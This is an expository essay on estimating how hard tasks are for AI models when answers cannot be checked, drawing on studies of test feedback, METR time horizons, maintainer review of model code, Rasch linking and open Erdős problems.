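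In Krsteski and Meyer's study, rank correlation fell from 0.399 to 0.225 when the predictor moved to a new benchmark that someone could still grade. The drop may well be larger for tasks that nobody can grade, but measuring it would require knowing how difficult those tasks are.

### The length of the shortest solution

A predictor wouldn't need training data if difficulty followed from the definition of the task. José Hernández-Orallo, one of the researchers behind the demand scales, has proposed measures of this kind based on the theory of computation. The idea is that a task is as difficult as its simplest acceptable solution is complex. One way to measure complexity comes from the computer scientist Leonid Levin:

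$$Kt = \min_p \left(\ell(p) + \log_2 t(p)\right)$$

Here $p$ is any program that solves the task, $\ell(p)$ is its length in bits, and $t(p)$ is the number of steps it takes to run. If the best program is 10 bits long and takes 1,024 steps, $Kt$ is 10 + 10 = 20. There are 1,024 programs of that length, so running each for 1,024 steps would take $2^{20}$ steps, or about a million. $Kt$ is therefore roughly the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps needed to find the solution by blind search.

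Hernández-Orallo applied this approach to puzzles in which people continue a series of letters, such as a, d, g, j. He used a simple artificial language in which a computer could search for the shortest rule behind each series. People tended to solve fewer of the series with complex rules.

Few real tasks allow such a search. Each candidate solution must be tested, which requires both a standard of success, which the war memorial lacks, and a grader, which the memorandum lacks. The search also quickly becomes infeasible, because each additional bit in the solution doubles the work. A 300-bit solution is about as long as a 40-character sentence, but a blind search for it would take more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe. Ignoring running time and looking only for the shortest program makes the problem worse, because mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can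 find it.

The measure also has to apply to the method or the proof rather than the final answer, because even a very hard problem can have a short answer. The answer to the competition problem is one of a thousand numbers, so it needs at most about 10 bits, and the verdict on Goldbach's conjecture needs only one. But nobody knows whether the conjecture has a proof, and the length of a known proof gives only an upper limit, because someone may find a shorter one.

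The length of a task's description is easy to measure but has little to do with difficulty. Goldbach's conjecture can be stated in one sentence, while the instructions for tracing an invoice to its supplier could fill several pages.

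## Whether being checkable makes a task easier

A predictor that learns only from gradable tasks would miss any difficulty that comes from being uncheckable. A short argument concludes that no such difficulty exists:

1. How difficult a task is depends only on its goal and on the solver's resources, such as skill, time, information and tools.
2. Whether an outsider can grade the result changes neither the goal nor the solver's resources.
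3. So difficulty does not depend on whether an outsider can grade the result.

Suppose the organisers of a mathematics competition lose the answer key while the contestants are still writing. Nobody can mark the scripts for now, but the problems are as hard as before. Similarly, people will be able to grade today's population forecast for 2050 once the actual figures are available, but that doesn't make the forecast any easier to produce today.

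The first premise fits all the notions of difficulty that philosophers have proposed. Required effort, chance of success and required ability all compare a goal with what the solver brings to it, and Hendrickx's version explicitly depends on the means open to the solver. The premise does presuppose a goal, so the argument doesn't apply to the war memorial, which has no agreed standard. (A strict grader makes a task look harder without making it so.)

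The second premise is less secure, because it treats all checking alike.

### A key for the grader and a test for the solver

An answer key in the organisers' safe doesn't help a contestant. But if the organisers told contestants whether each proposed answer was right, a contestant could try all thousand possible numbers and succeed without doing any mathematics. This feedback is a resource, like a calculator or an extra hour, because it gives the contestant access to the same key.

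| | Solver can test an answer | Solver can't test an answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsider can grade it** | Factoring 8,051: multiply 83 by 97 | Closed-book history examination: only the examiner has the key |
| **Outsider can't grade it** | Recalling the name of a childhood friend whom nobody else remembers | Bare verdict on Goldbach's conjecture; forecast for 2050 |

(Strictly, recalling the friend's name is a checkable task, since the solver recognises the right name. But an outsider who wanted to grade the answer would have no way of doing so.)

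The argument that a task's difficulty is independent of whether its answer can be checked works when we compare the history examination with the verdict on the conjecture. Neither solver gets any feedback, so the examiner's key gives us no reason to think the examination is easier than the verdict. Factoring is different from the verdict, and the argument fails there, because someone factoring a number can check each answer, discard the wrong ones and keep trying.

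The value of a test depends on how many attempts the solver can make. Suppose a solver has a 30% chance of being right on each independent attempt and has time for five. With a test, the solver stops at the first right answer and succeeds 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% of the time. A solver who has no test and picks one of the five answers at random succeeds 30% of the time. This difference is equivalent to making the task 2.4 units easier on the Rasch scale. The gain disappears if the attempts all fail for the same reason, such as a fact that the solver doesn't know.

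Being able to check an answer doesn't guarantee that a task is easy. Mathematicians can check any proposed proof of Goldbach's conjecture, but they still haven't found a proof. Many tasks can also be checked only in part. A lawyer can look up whether a court has overruled a case she cites in her memorandum, but not whether a court would uphold the clause the memorandum is about.

If nobody can check an answer, the solver can't either, so uncheckable tasks never come with a complete test, while some checkable tasks do. In this respect, a model's record on closed-book questions, where it has no tests to run, is a better guide to how it will do on uncheckable tasks than its record on programming tasks where it can run the tests as it works.

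### Giving and withholding feedback

Software researchers have measured how much tests help a solver by comparing its performance when the tests are provided and when they are withheld. In *TDFlow*, Han, Maddikayala and colleagues (2025) ran a system of several cooperating language models on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. The system solved 94.3% of the problems when it received the human-written tests that normally stay hidden until grading, and 68.0% when it had to write its own. Its odds of success were almost eight times higher with the human-written tests, equivalent to a reduction in difficulty of about two Rasch units.

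However, some of the improvement could come from the clearer goal the tests provided, not just from their feedback. For example, a bug report may require only that a function reject bad input, while the test specifies which inputs count as bad.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested feedback that reveals almost nothing about the goal. They gave ten models chains of 20 programming requests, 280 chains in all, in which each request builds on the code the model has already written. Hidden tests graded the code after every request. When the models learned nothing about the results, they completed 51% of the chains on average. Completion rose to 59% when a model that failed a request received a message that verification had failed and had one chance to repair its work.

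The hidden tests ran in both conditions, so the existence of an answer key can't explain the difference. The extra attempt can't explain it either, since restarting a model on the same code without the message did not help. The effect is about a third of a Rasch unit, much smaller than in TDFlow, which is unsurprising given how little the message contained. When Cuadron and Gupta named the failing tests for two of the models, one message helped about as much as three rounds of telling the model only that its code was rejected.

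These models couldn't reliably check their own work, so they had more to gain from outside feedback. When Cuadron and Gupta asked them whether a finished piece of code was correct, they were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Tests that models write for themselves don't seem to be much better. In the coding benchmark *FeatureArc* (2026), a model's own final test passed in 73.8% of stages. Of those stages, 52.7% also passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages. Han and colleagues' system did much better when it wrote tests that failed on the faulty code and passed on the reference solution. It solved 93.3% of those problems, although they may also have been easier in other ways.

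Feedback can even let a model succeed at tasks it otherwise never solves. On three of the eight hard hardware-design tasks in *Trace2Skill* (2026), a model never succeeded without detailed feedback during its attempts, but with it succeeded in 1, 11 and 35 of 80 attempts. If difficulty were fitted without a prior, these tasks would have infinite difficulty when the model lacked detailed feedback and finite difficulty when it had it. Feedback made the most striking difference on these tasks, so they probably exaggerate its usual value.

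The effect may be smaller when a solver can only inspect its own work. *Verify by Doing* (2026) describes a system that gathers evidence about its candidate answers but never receives an outside verdict. Removing its ability to gather evidence lowered its average score on the benchmark AutomationBench by 2.7 percentage points and also lowered its scores on GDPval's open-ended tasks.

### Messy tasks

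METR's ordinary results contain indirect evidence about feedback. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 properties they associated with messy real-world work, such as unusual constraints or opponents who exploit mistakes, and gave a task one point for each property it had. One property, "not purely automatic scoring", applies when a person has to do some of the scoring or the task has rules that the scoring program doesn't check. Another, "no provided verification mechanisms", applies when the solver has no ready way to check an answer or score during the task.

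For each extra point of messiness, models' success rate was about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length predicted. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation in success that length did not (R² = 0.25). If the independence argument is right about the grader's key, scoring by hand should not lower success on its own, but the lack of a test should. Kwa and colleagues report only the effect of the total score, so their result doesn't show whether this is true.

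The 8-point penalty is relative to other tasks that take people equally long. If missing feedback also slows people down, the task's length already includes their extra time, and the penalty is an additional loss for models. People may share some of this loss, because METR excludes their failed attempts when it calculates length.

The penalty is probably too large, as Kwa and colleagues warn, because they chose the properties partly with models' weaknesses in mind. It also can't keep growing at the same rate as scores rise. The average task scored 3.2 points and none scored above 8, but Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. At 15 points, the same line would put models' success rate 96 percentage points below their rate on an average task.

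Between January 2023 and May 2025, models' success rates on tasks of less than an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both the messier and the less messy half. This suggests that models were behind on messy work but had not reached a limit.

Kwa and colleagues also read transcripts of the models' attempts and found that they often couldn't tell whether their solution was correct when they had no easy way to check it. Two of the tasks that were hardest for models, relative to how long they take people, required guessing a hidden function and discouraged making many observations of it. People can solve such tasks in the recorded time, so the models' poor results are evidence that feedback matters more to models than to people, at least on these two tasks.

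Software tasks that a model can easily and repeatedly check for itself are at the other extreme. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that models' 50% time horizon is about 20 times longer on such tasks than on METR's, provided that the tasks need few new ideas. Assuming $\beta = 1$, a horizon 20 times longer would raise a model's chance of success from 50% to 95% on a task as long as its METR horizon. The paper's explanation is that a model can write a set of tests and then spend a very long time improving its work against them, so a bad decision along the way rarely makes the whole attempt fail.

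This rough estimate is based on one researcher's experience and some early results, but other evidence also suggests a large gap. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, models have to rebuild a program without seeing its source code. According to Clark (2026), they can run the original from the command line to see what their own version should produce. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics program in 14 hours, work that Epoch AI believes would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Models may have seen the original code in training, but they also rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised.

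METR's tasks all have graders, so a missing grader can't explain their shorter horizons. Redwood Research sorts tasks into those that a model can easily check for itself, those that only its trainers or graders can readily check, and those that are hard for anyone to check. It judges the gap in performance to be much larger between the first two groups than between the last two. If so, a model's ability to check its own work affects its performance more than a grader's ability to check it.

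Easily checked tasks may differ in other ways, though. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* suggested that models do well on such tasks partly because the work is easy to divide and delegate. If that is the main reason, a long task that can't be divided might be just as hard with a test as without one.

### Narrower goals

People who need an automatic grade also tend to set the solver a narrower goal. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) notes that most coding benchmarks rely on unit tests, which are small programs that each check one piece of behaviour, such as whether a button saves a file. These tests are precise and repeatable, but poorly suited to work such as interface design, because they can't easily check whether users will find the button.

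METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared the two standards on the same work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects, and its code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the attempts to see whether the projects could merge (adopt) the code as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but the staff judged none of the 15 ready to merge. With so few attempts, the true rate of mergeable code could still be as high as 18%.

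Most of the problems were outside the core function. All four attempts that had passed included too few tests of their own, and three had poor documentation, but only one had a fault in the core function. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make these attempts usable, about a third of the time the maintainers had spent on an issue.

For a later study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR had four project maintainers review 296 pull requests (PRs), or proposed code changes, that five models had written for 95 SWE-bench Verified issues. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written them. They also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had previously accepted, and approved only 68% of those. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% would become an adjusted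 rate of 50%.

Before the adjustment, the models' approval rates were 34.9 percentage points below their automatic test scores. Afterwards, they were 24.2 points below. Almost a third of the original gap was therefore due to maintainers' general tendency to reject work, including human solutions that had previously been accepted. The adjusted approval rate also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but METR regards this as weak evidence because the result depends on which models are included.

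Neither study shows that uncheckable work is harder. In both, people judged the same code by two standards, and the stricter standard covered more of what a project needs. Maintainers can also check whether code is good enough to merge, although reviewing it takes more effort than running a test. If a model passes the automatic tests on 60% of issues and has an adjusted approval rate of 36%, the stricter standard adds about one Rasch unit of difficulty, and it would be a mistake to attribute that unit to the work being uncheckable.

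An automatic standard can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that the tests in a pull request may accept only their author's own change and fail other valid solutions. METR found this in only one of the 27 issues for which maintainers reviewed code that had failed the tests, so leniency seems to have been the bigger problem in its sample.

The models had one attempt and no feedback from the maintainers, while human developers usually revise their code after a review. METR therefore doesn't claim that models can't write acceptable code. A maintainer's comments would both explain the stricter standard and give the solver a way to check its work, so an experiment that allowed revisions would need to separate the two effects.

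### Practice on gradable tasks

Whether a task has a grader can also affect the solver's skill. Developers train language models by having them attempt large numbers of tasks, scoring the results automatically and strengthening whatever led to high scores. METR points out in its note on the limits of its method that developers can train models this way on anything that can be graded automatically. Automatically graded benchmarks therefore tend to overestimate how well models do on real work, unless their tasks are more realistic than the ones developers train on.

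Training creates another exception to the second premise. A task's grader doesn't help the model while it solves that task, but graders for thousands of similar tasks may have helped to train the model. If a model has an ability of 2 on the kinds of task that developers can grade automatically and 1 on other kinds, it will succeed on 73% of gradable tasks with a difficulty of 1 and on 50% of ungradable tasks that are equally hard for people.

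The effect depends on the kind of task, not on whether a particular task has an answer key. A model trained on competition mathematics will do just as well on a competition problem whose answer key has been lost. It may be worse at judging what a client needs to know, because few automatic graders reward that. Redwood Research thinks that models' judgement is improving more slowly than their general ability to carry out tasks, particularly in areas where training with automatic graders is difficult.

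Developers can also reward work that no fixed set of tests covers. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports a gain of 13.3 percentage points on a private benchmark from training coding models on signals from users' feedback. If methods like this work well, the advantage of gradable tasks should shrink, although users can reward only what they notice.

### Measuring and correcting the differences

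A defender of a common scale can reply that each of these differences is in the solver's resources, the solver's training or the goal, and that researchers can study all three on gradable tasks.

This reply is strongest for the solver's test. If uncheckable tasks are harder only because the solver can't test answers, researchers can reproduce that condition by hiding the tests for checkable tasks. "No test available" would then vary among graded tasks, so its weight in Fischer's formula could be estimated. But the weight seems to vary widely. If a model succeeds 50% of the time with a test, removing the test would lower that to 42% based on the effect of Cuadron and Gupta's message, or to 11% based on the effect of Han and colleagues' tests. A useful correction would have to be estimated from similar work with similar feedback.

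Feedback helps people as well as models, but there is less evidence about how much it helps people. Han and colleagues cite a trial with 24 professional engineers, in which those who wrote tests before their code passed 18% more of the functional tests but took 16% longer. Writing the tests probably explains some of the extra time, so a person given a ready-made test might finish faster. Measures based on human time can therefore capture part of the effect of feedback on people and still miss the additional penalty for models.

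METR's second study already provides a method for applying a stricter standard. Experts grade a sample of answers by the full standard, grade some human work in the same way, and adjust the automatic scores. This matters equally for people and models, since anyone would find it harder to write code that maintainers accept than code that only passes the tests. The standard should be the same for both. If a lawyer's recorded hours are for a memorandum that was ready to send, but the model only had to state the law correctly, its success rate will make it look too capable. The method would work for the memorandum because senior lawyers can grade a sample. The verdict on Goldbach's conjecture doesn't need this correction, because it only has to be right.

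Practice on gradable tasks matters mainly for models. People also learn from marked exercises, and a law graduate may be better at examinations than at legal practice, but few people have practised on automatically graded tasks nearly as much as models have. Researchers could estimate the effect of this practice by comparing a model with professionals on two sets of expert-graded tasks, one similar to the model's training tasks and one not. However, developers rarely publish enough about their training for an outsider to sort tasks this way. The estimate would also apply to only one model, and could become obsolete if the developer trained the next one on different work.

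## Linking checkable and uncheckable tasks, and testing the link

Researchers can estimate corrections for feedback, standards and practice on tasks that someone can grade. To apply these corrections to a legal memorandum, they first have to put the memorandum on the same scale as those tasks. Examination boards face a similar problem when they compare this year's paper with last year's, and solve it by linking, or placing two sets of tasks on one scale using something the sets share.

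### How testers link two examinations

Suppose an exam board sets two papers, A and B, and wants to compare the difficulty of their questions. It can give both papers to the same candidates. If candidates with an ability of 1 on A's scale answer a question on B correctly 27% of the time, the Rasch model gives that question a difficulty of 2 on A's scale.

Sun and colleagues used shared solvers when they wrote new questions to fill gaps in existing benchmarks. They already had an ability estimate $\theta_j$ for each of their models. Each model attempted a new question $K_j$ times and got it right $c_j$ times, and a program then found the difficulty that made those results most likely:

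$$\hat{b} = \arg\max_b \sum_j \left[c_j \log \sigma(\theta_j - b) + (K_j - c_j) \log(1 - \sigma(\theta_j - b))\right]$$

This puts the new question on the old scale without refitting anything else. But the formula contains $c_j$, the number of correct answers, so every new question needs an answer key. Sun and colleagues had GPT-5.4 check the answers to the new questions and had human experts review the questions they kept.

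The board can instead give the papers to different candidates and include some of the same questions in both. Suppose ten shared questions have an average difficulty of 0.4 when the board fits paper A alone and −0.3 when it fits paper B alone. Adding 0.7 to every difficulty on B then puts both papers on the same scale.

Neither design works if nobody can mark paper B. Shared candidates are useful only if the board knows how they did on both papers. With shared questions, the board could learn how able B's candidates are, but the other questions on B would have no marks, so there would be no difficulty estimates to adjust. Similarly, a mathematician's competition results may show that she is excellent without showing whether her opinion about Goldbach's conjecture is right.

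The remaining option is an outside anchor, a quantity that people can measure the same way for both sets of tasks without grading the uncheckable ones. Candidates include completion time, judged difficulty, and predictions of difficulty from task features or model signals.

### The linking argument

Anyone who uses an anchor to compare a checkable task with an uncheckable one is relying on an argument like this:

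1. The anchor predicts success on checkable tasks.
2. People can measure the anchor for uncheckable tasks.
3. The relation between the anchor and success is the same for both kinds of task.
4. So a checkable and an uncheckable task with the same anchor value give a solver the same chance of success.

If a company links tasks by how long they take people, for example, it would use its model's success rate on four-hour programming tasks to estimate the model's chance of success on a memorandum that takes a lawyer four hours.

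Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion holds only on average. GPT-5's results on two-hour tasks showed how far individual tasks can be from the average.

The first premise can be tested on graded tasks, and is well supported for completion time on METR's software tasks. The second holds for time and judgements, although an hour may mean something different when nobody can tell whether the work is finished. Most of the doubt concerns the third premise, that the relation carries over.

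A similar assumption appears in research on training. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers training an AI system on tasks that people can supervise so that it will do well on "fuzzy" tasks that they can't. One of its conditions for success is that performance on the training tasks reliably indicates performance on the fuzzy ones. Another is that this remains true when the system moves from training to real use.

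### Why nobody can test the third premise directly

The link cannot be tested directly, because that would require comparing success rates on checkable and uncheckable tasks with the same anchor value, and nobody can calculate a success rate for uncheckable tasks. Finding a practical way to grade those tasks would make them checkable.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) faced this obstacle in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. They wanted to know how well models trained on easy questions would do on questions too hard for people to label correctly, but they had to test on hard questions with reliable labels, such as college science problems. They acknowledge that their results may not extend to unsolved scientific questions.

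Testers have a name for the kind of failure to look for. Differential item functioning occurs when a question is harder for one group of examinees than for another group of equal ability. Suppose an arithmetic paper includes a problem about cricket scores. Among pupils who score 30 out of 40 on the whole paper, 70% of those who know cricket answer it correctly, but only 50% of the others do. In the Rasch model, the problem has an extra difficulty $\gamma$ for pupils who don't know the game:

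$$P = \sigma(\theta - b - \gamma)$$

Here $\gamma$ is about 0.85, the difference between the log-odds of 70% and 50%.

In the linking argument, the two groups contain tasks instead of people, and the anchor replaces ability. The third premise amounts to assuming that $\gamma$ is zero, meaning that a memorandum is no harder than a programming task with the same anchor value. The board can estimate $\gamma$ for the cricket problem because it has marked both groups' answers. It can't do the same for the memorandum, because memoranda can't be graded and so have no known success rate.

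Even when every answer has been marked, testers can miss a difference that affects every problem. If the whole paper were about cricket and every problem were 0.85 units harder for the same pupils, their total scores would fall. The board would then match them with less able pupils from the other group, and no single problem would look unusually hard for them. To detect the difference, the board would need evidence from outside the paper, such as the pupils' results in a different arithmetic examination.

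### How much the relation varies among checkable tasks

The relation between time and success seems to vary a great deal even between fields where programs can grade the work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated time horizons from published benchmark results in several fields. For software, competition mathematics and scientific questions, the best models' horizons were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes. For visual computer use, where a model operates websites and desktop programs, they were 40 to 100 times shorter.

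If a model's horizon for software is 100 minutes, the simple formula $p = h/(h + t)$, where $h$ is the horizon and $t$ is the time a human needs for the task, gives it a 91% chance of completing a ten-minute software task. If its horizon for computer use is 40 times shorter, its chance on a ten-minute computer task is 20%, and if it is 100 times shorter, 9%. Someone who linked the two kinds of task by human time would have predicted 91% for both.

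These figures describe models from early 2025. METR found that horizons for computer use were growing about as fast as those for software, but were roughly two years behind. Poor tools may explain the gap. OSWorld's developers attributed 75% of failures on their computer-use benchmark to inaccurate mouse clicks, though clicking accurately takes a person almost no time. METR adds that this may not explain the poor results on WebArena, where models could read web pages as text.

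Part of the gap may also come from how people measured the times. OSWorld's times are the lengths of demonstrations, adjusted for the 28% of tasks that people failed, whereas METR's own times come mostly from professionals who were new to the task. METR also lacked OSWorld results for tasks of different lengths, so it assumed that success declined with length as it does on software tasks. But to explain the whole gap, these differences would need to have a larger effect than the difference between METR's maintainers and contractors, whose times differed by a factor of 14 to 19.

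In some fields, the length of a task hardly affects whether a model succeeds. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR calculates that at this rate the model's success would fall below 50% only for videos of more than 1,000 minutes. Video length is a poor substitute for the time a person would need to answer, since a person can skip through the video. But METR also ran GPT-4o-mini on questions labelled with the length of the relevant parts, and again found no clear effect. METR suspects that longer videos don't require more steps of reasoning.

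One argument for linking is that the horizons for software, mathematics and science were fairly close together, although the work is quite different. Writing a memorandum also has more in common with these kinds of work than with clicking on small buttons. If its horizon were within a factor of four of the software horizon, the prediction would still be informative, though it could be 67% when the true chance of success was 33%.

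The sample of fields weakens that defence. METR says its evidence comes mostly from areas in which AI systems are relatively good, and that the main skills of occupations such as management and nursing are largely missing. It doesn't know how much easier benchmarks are for models than real work in the same field, or whether the difference changes over time. According to METR's note on limitations, its developers also mostly design tasks that models can't yet do but may manage within a year or two, which could make tasks of a given length unusually easy or hard.

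### Hiding a known answer key

Researchers can't test the third premise directly, but they can test parts of it. For example, they can treat checkable tasks as uncheckable by hiding the answers until everyone has recorded their estimates of difficulty. They can then reveal the answers and check whether tasks with equal estimates had equal success rates.

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, also used a hidden answer key, to test how accurately language models judge answers. They wanted the models to screen possible answers to 500 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, that had gone unanswered for at least two years. They tested the models on 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of extremely hard questions by subject experts, without showing the models the correct answers.

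The judges were unreliable. In one procedure, OpenAI's o3 checked each answer repeatedly for factual and logical errors and for relevance to the question, and approved it only if it passed every stage. It approved 34% of the correct answers, and 31% of the answers it approved were correct. Nie and colleagues then tested the judges on 30 Stack Exchange questions with known answers and found a similar pattern of accuracy.

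Neither set of questions is a perfect substitute for the unanswered ones. Nie and colleagues chose the exam partly because its questions resemble the unanswered ones in difficulty. But a hidden-key test can't assume this, because it amounts to claiming that tasks with known answers are as hard as tasks without them. The 30 Stack Exchange questions met the same selection criteria as the other 500, except that someone had answered them, but a question that attracts a good answer is probably easier, on average, than one that goes unanswered for years.

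Every task in a hidden-key test is one that somebody has solved, so the judges may look better than they would on unsolved problems. The same concern applies to the tests of LLM compare.

Nie and colleagues also used judged difficulty to choose their unanswered questions. OpenAI's o4-mini estimated the chance that experts could solve each one, and they discarded questions with an average estimate above 70%. After this and other filters, the average estimate fell from 78% to 32%. That is weak evidence that the remaining questions were harder, because discarding high estimates lowers the average even if the estimates are unrelated to difficulty. A second judge not used in the selection would have provided a better check.

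### Paying experts to grade a sample

When the only obstacle to grading is cost or a lack of expertise, researchers can pay experts to grade a sample, then compare the success rate with the rate predicted from the anchor.

Nie and colleagues asked specialists, and in some cases the people who had posted the questions, to check answers that their judge had approved. The judge had approved answers to 144 questions, and the specialists checked 91 of these. They found correct answers to 10 of the 91 (11%), far below the 31% on the exam.

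The judge may be less accurate on unanswered questions, or a smaller share of the models' answers to them may have been correct, which would have given the judge more wrong answers to approve by mistake. About 13% of the models' answers to the exam questions were correct, judging by the published error rates. If only about 4% of the answers to the Stack Exchange questions were correct, 11% of the judge's approvals would be correct even with the same error rates as on the exam. The sample can't be used to distinguish between these explanations, because the specialists didn't grade the answers that the judge had rejected.

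In a smaller check, reviewers graded every answer that four models gave to 25 of the questions. Only one of the 100 answers was correct. o3 answered none of the 25 correctly, although it had answered about 20% of the exam questions correctly. If the two sets were equally hard for o3, the chance of it failing all 25 would be about 0.4%.

The way the questions were chosen makes this less convincing evidence that the unanswered questions are harder than the exam, since questions chosen partly because certain models fail them will look hard for those models. When human reviewers made the final selection, they had seen answers from three of the four models, including o3, and could treat obviously wrong answers as a sign that a question was hard. An earlier filter had used answers from the fourth model.

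A company can avoid both problems by choosing memoranda at random before anyone has seen the model's work and paying lawyers to grade all of them. The sample would still represent only tasks that experts can grade. Nie and colleagues left 53 of the 144 questions unchecked, partly because verifying them was beyond their expertise, and those questions may differ from the ones they checked. No one today could reliably grade a bare verdict on the conjecture or a forecast for 2050, however much they were paid.

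### Waiting for answers

The conjecture and the forecast may become checkable in time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) collects 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. All were open in August 2026, and by 29 October people or AI systems had settled 17 of them.

Nobody could have graded a bare "true" or "false" for any of these conjectures in August, but anyone who recorded a model's verdicts then could now grade 17 of them. If judges had also compared the difficulty of the conjectures with that of competition problems, a researcher could check whether the model did equally well on problems and conjectures that the judges thought equally hard. With only 17 true-or-false verdicts, though, a model guessing at random would get 12 or more right about 7% of the time.

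The collection also shows how widely difficulty can vary among problems that an expert groups together. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős's problems, chose the 68 problems that seemed most difficult and interesting. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports attempts at them by a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, which tried some problems several times and with different budgets. The model disproved one conjecture in all six attempts and proved another in all four. It settled three more in some attempts but not others, and failed in all 172 attempts at the remaining problems. Bloom was not trying to rank the 68, but anyone who used his selection as an anchor would have given them all the same chance of being solved.

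The problems that people settle first are probably the easiest for current methods, so a model's success rate on the first 17 may be higher than its eventual rate on all 68. This bias shrinks as more problems are settled, but some may stay open for decades.

Collections like this also favour problems with checkable solutions. A model has to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step. So, as with Goldbach's conjecture, only a verdict given without a proof is uncheckable. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, which describes a separate collection of open problems, likewise says a problem qualifies only if a computer can verify its solution.

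Writing a proof in Lean can be a large task in itself. After an OpenAI model settled another of Erdős's conjectures with an 18-page proof, the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove an advanced result that the paper could cite. A model that finds a correct argument but runs out of money before formalising it gets no credit, so success rates on these problems depend on the work of formalisation as well as the difficulty of the mathematics.

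Waiting works differently for forecasts, because one outcome isn't enough to judge a probability. Judging a forecaster takes many predictions. If she gives 100 events a 70% chance, about 70 of them should happen. She can build such a record within a few years by forecasting events a few months away. But recent trends are often a good guide to events that close, so the record may be weak evidence of how good her forecast for 2050 is.

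### Comparing several anchors

The last test requires no grades for the uncheckable tasks. If two anchors measure the same difficulty, they should put tasks in roughly the same order. In each of four collections of questions, Hase and colleagues compared up to six measures of difficulty, including school grade, expert ratings, the number of reasoning steps, and the length of the question and answer. The correlations between measures were fairly low, but whichever measure was used to rank the questions, the model they tested did worse on the harder ones. The measures therefore seem to capture different aspects of difficulty.

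In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) compared similar measures with Rasch difficulties. They fitted these difficulties to the results of more than 4,000 language models on each of six collections. Most correlations were close to zero. The table gives the two highest and two of the negative ones. MATH has competition problems, GSM8K has primary-school arithmetic problems, and MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions in many subjects.

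| Measure | Collection | Rank correlation with fitted difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | MATH | 0.56 |
| Number of reasoning steps | GSM8K | 0.49 |
| Number of reasoning steps | MATH | −0.08 |
| Length of the answer | MMLU-Pro | −0.28 |

The fitted difficulties seem sound, since newer models that Kordi and colleagues had left out of the fit also did worse on the questions rated harder. Kordi and colleagues conclude that language models find different things hard than people do. This may be true, but most of the measures they compared are poor evidence of what people find hard. The length of an answer has little to do with how hard people find the question, and a grade level shows when pupils study a subject but not which questions in it they get wrong.

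Human ratings of difficulty are more relevant, and they don't agree closely with models' results either. *RIDE* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.34 between ratings of 2,000 mathematics questions and difficulties fitted to the results of 35 models. Ding and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo judge which of two questions was harder, and its choices did not closely match people's.

A link between two tasks is harder to interpret when measures of difficulty correlate weakly. Suppose a model succeeds on 60% of four-hour tasks and on 30% of tasks that experts rate 8 out of 10 for difficulty. For a memorandum that takes four hours and is rated 8, the predicted chance of success would be 60% based on time and 30% based on the rating. Both percentages can be accurate, because they are averages over different groups of tasks. Graded tasks that take about four hours and are rated about 8 give a better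 estimate, if there are enough of them.

Researchers can also check whether the relation between two anchors stays the same across kinds of task. Suppose experts give four-hour programming tasks an average difficulty rating of 5 and four-hour memoranda an average of 8. The two kinds of task are equally hard by time but not by rating, so the company could infer, without grading any memoranda, that at least one of the anchors probably relates to success differently for memoranda.

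Equal average ratings would be only mildly reassuring. Experts may base their ratings partly on how long they expect a task to take, so the two anchors could share errors. Both could also miss the same source of difficulty. For instance, the lack of a test may make a model much more likely to fail without changing the hours a lawyer takes or the rating she gives. And the comparison covers only tasks that people have both timed and rated, which are likely to be well defined and have a clear end.

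### What a mistake in the link would cost

Since none of these tests can establish the third premise, it helps to know how wrong a prediction would be if the premise were false. If a model has a time horizon $h$ of 8 hours and a memorandum takes a lawyer $t$ = 4 hours, then with $p = h/(h + t)$, the model's chance of giving sound advice is 8 / (8 + 4), or 67%.

Now suppose the memorandum is three times harder than its 4-hour rating, meaning that the model is as likely to fail on it as on a checkable 12-hour task. The model's chance of producing a sound memorandum is then 8 / (8 + 12), or 40%. The company will get two sound memoranda out of five instead of the two out of three it expected. The result doesn't depend much on the exact curve. With the average slope that METR found on its own tasks, the chances would be 65% for a 4-hour task and 41% for a 12-hour task, instead of 67% and 40%.

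| How much harder than its rating | Equivalent checkable task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| No harder | 4 hours | 67% |
| 1.4 times | 5.6 hours | 59% |
| 3 times | 12 hours | 40% |
| 8 times | 32 hours | 20% |
| 40 times | 160 hours | 5% |

Differences of all these sizes occur among checkable tasks. In programming, telling models only that their code had failed changed their odds of success by a factor of about 1.4, and giving them the full tests changed the odds by a factor of almost 8. The factor of 40 is the lower end of METR's range for the gap between software and visual computer use. The factor of 3 for a memorandum is therefore an illustration rather than an estimate, and the evidence doesn't rule out a larger one.

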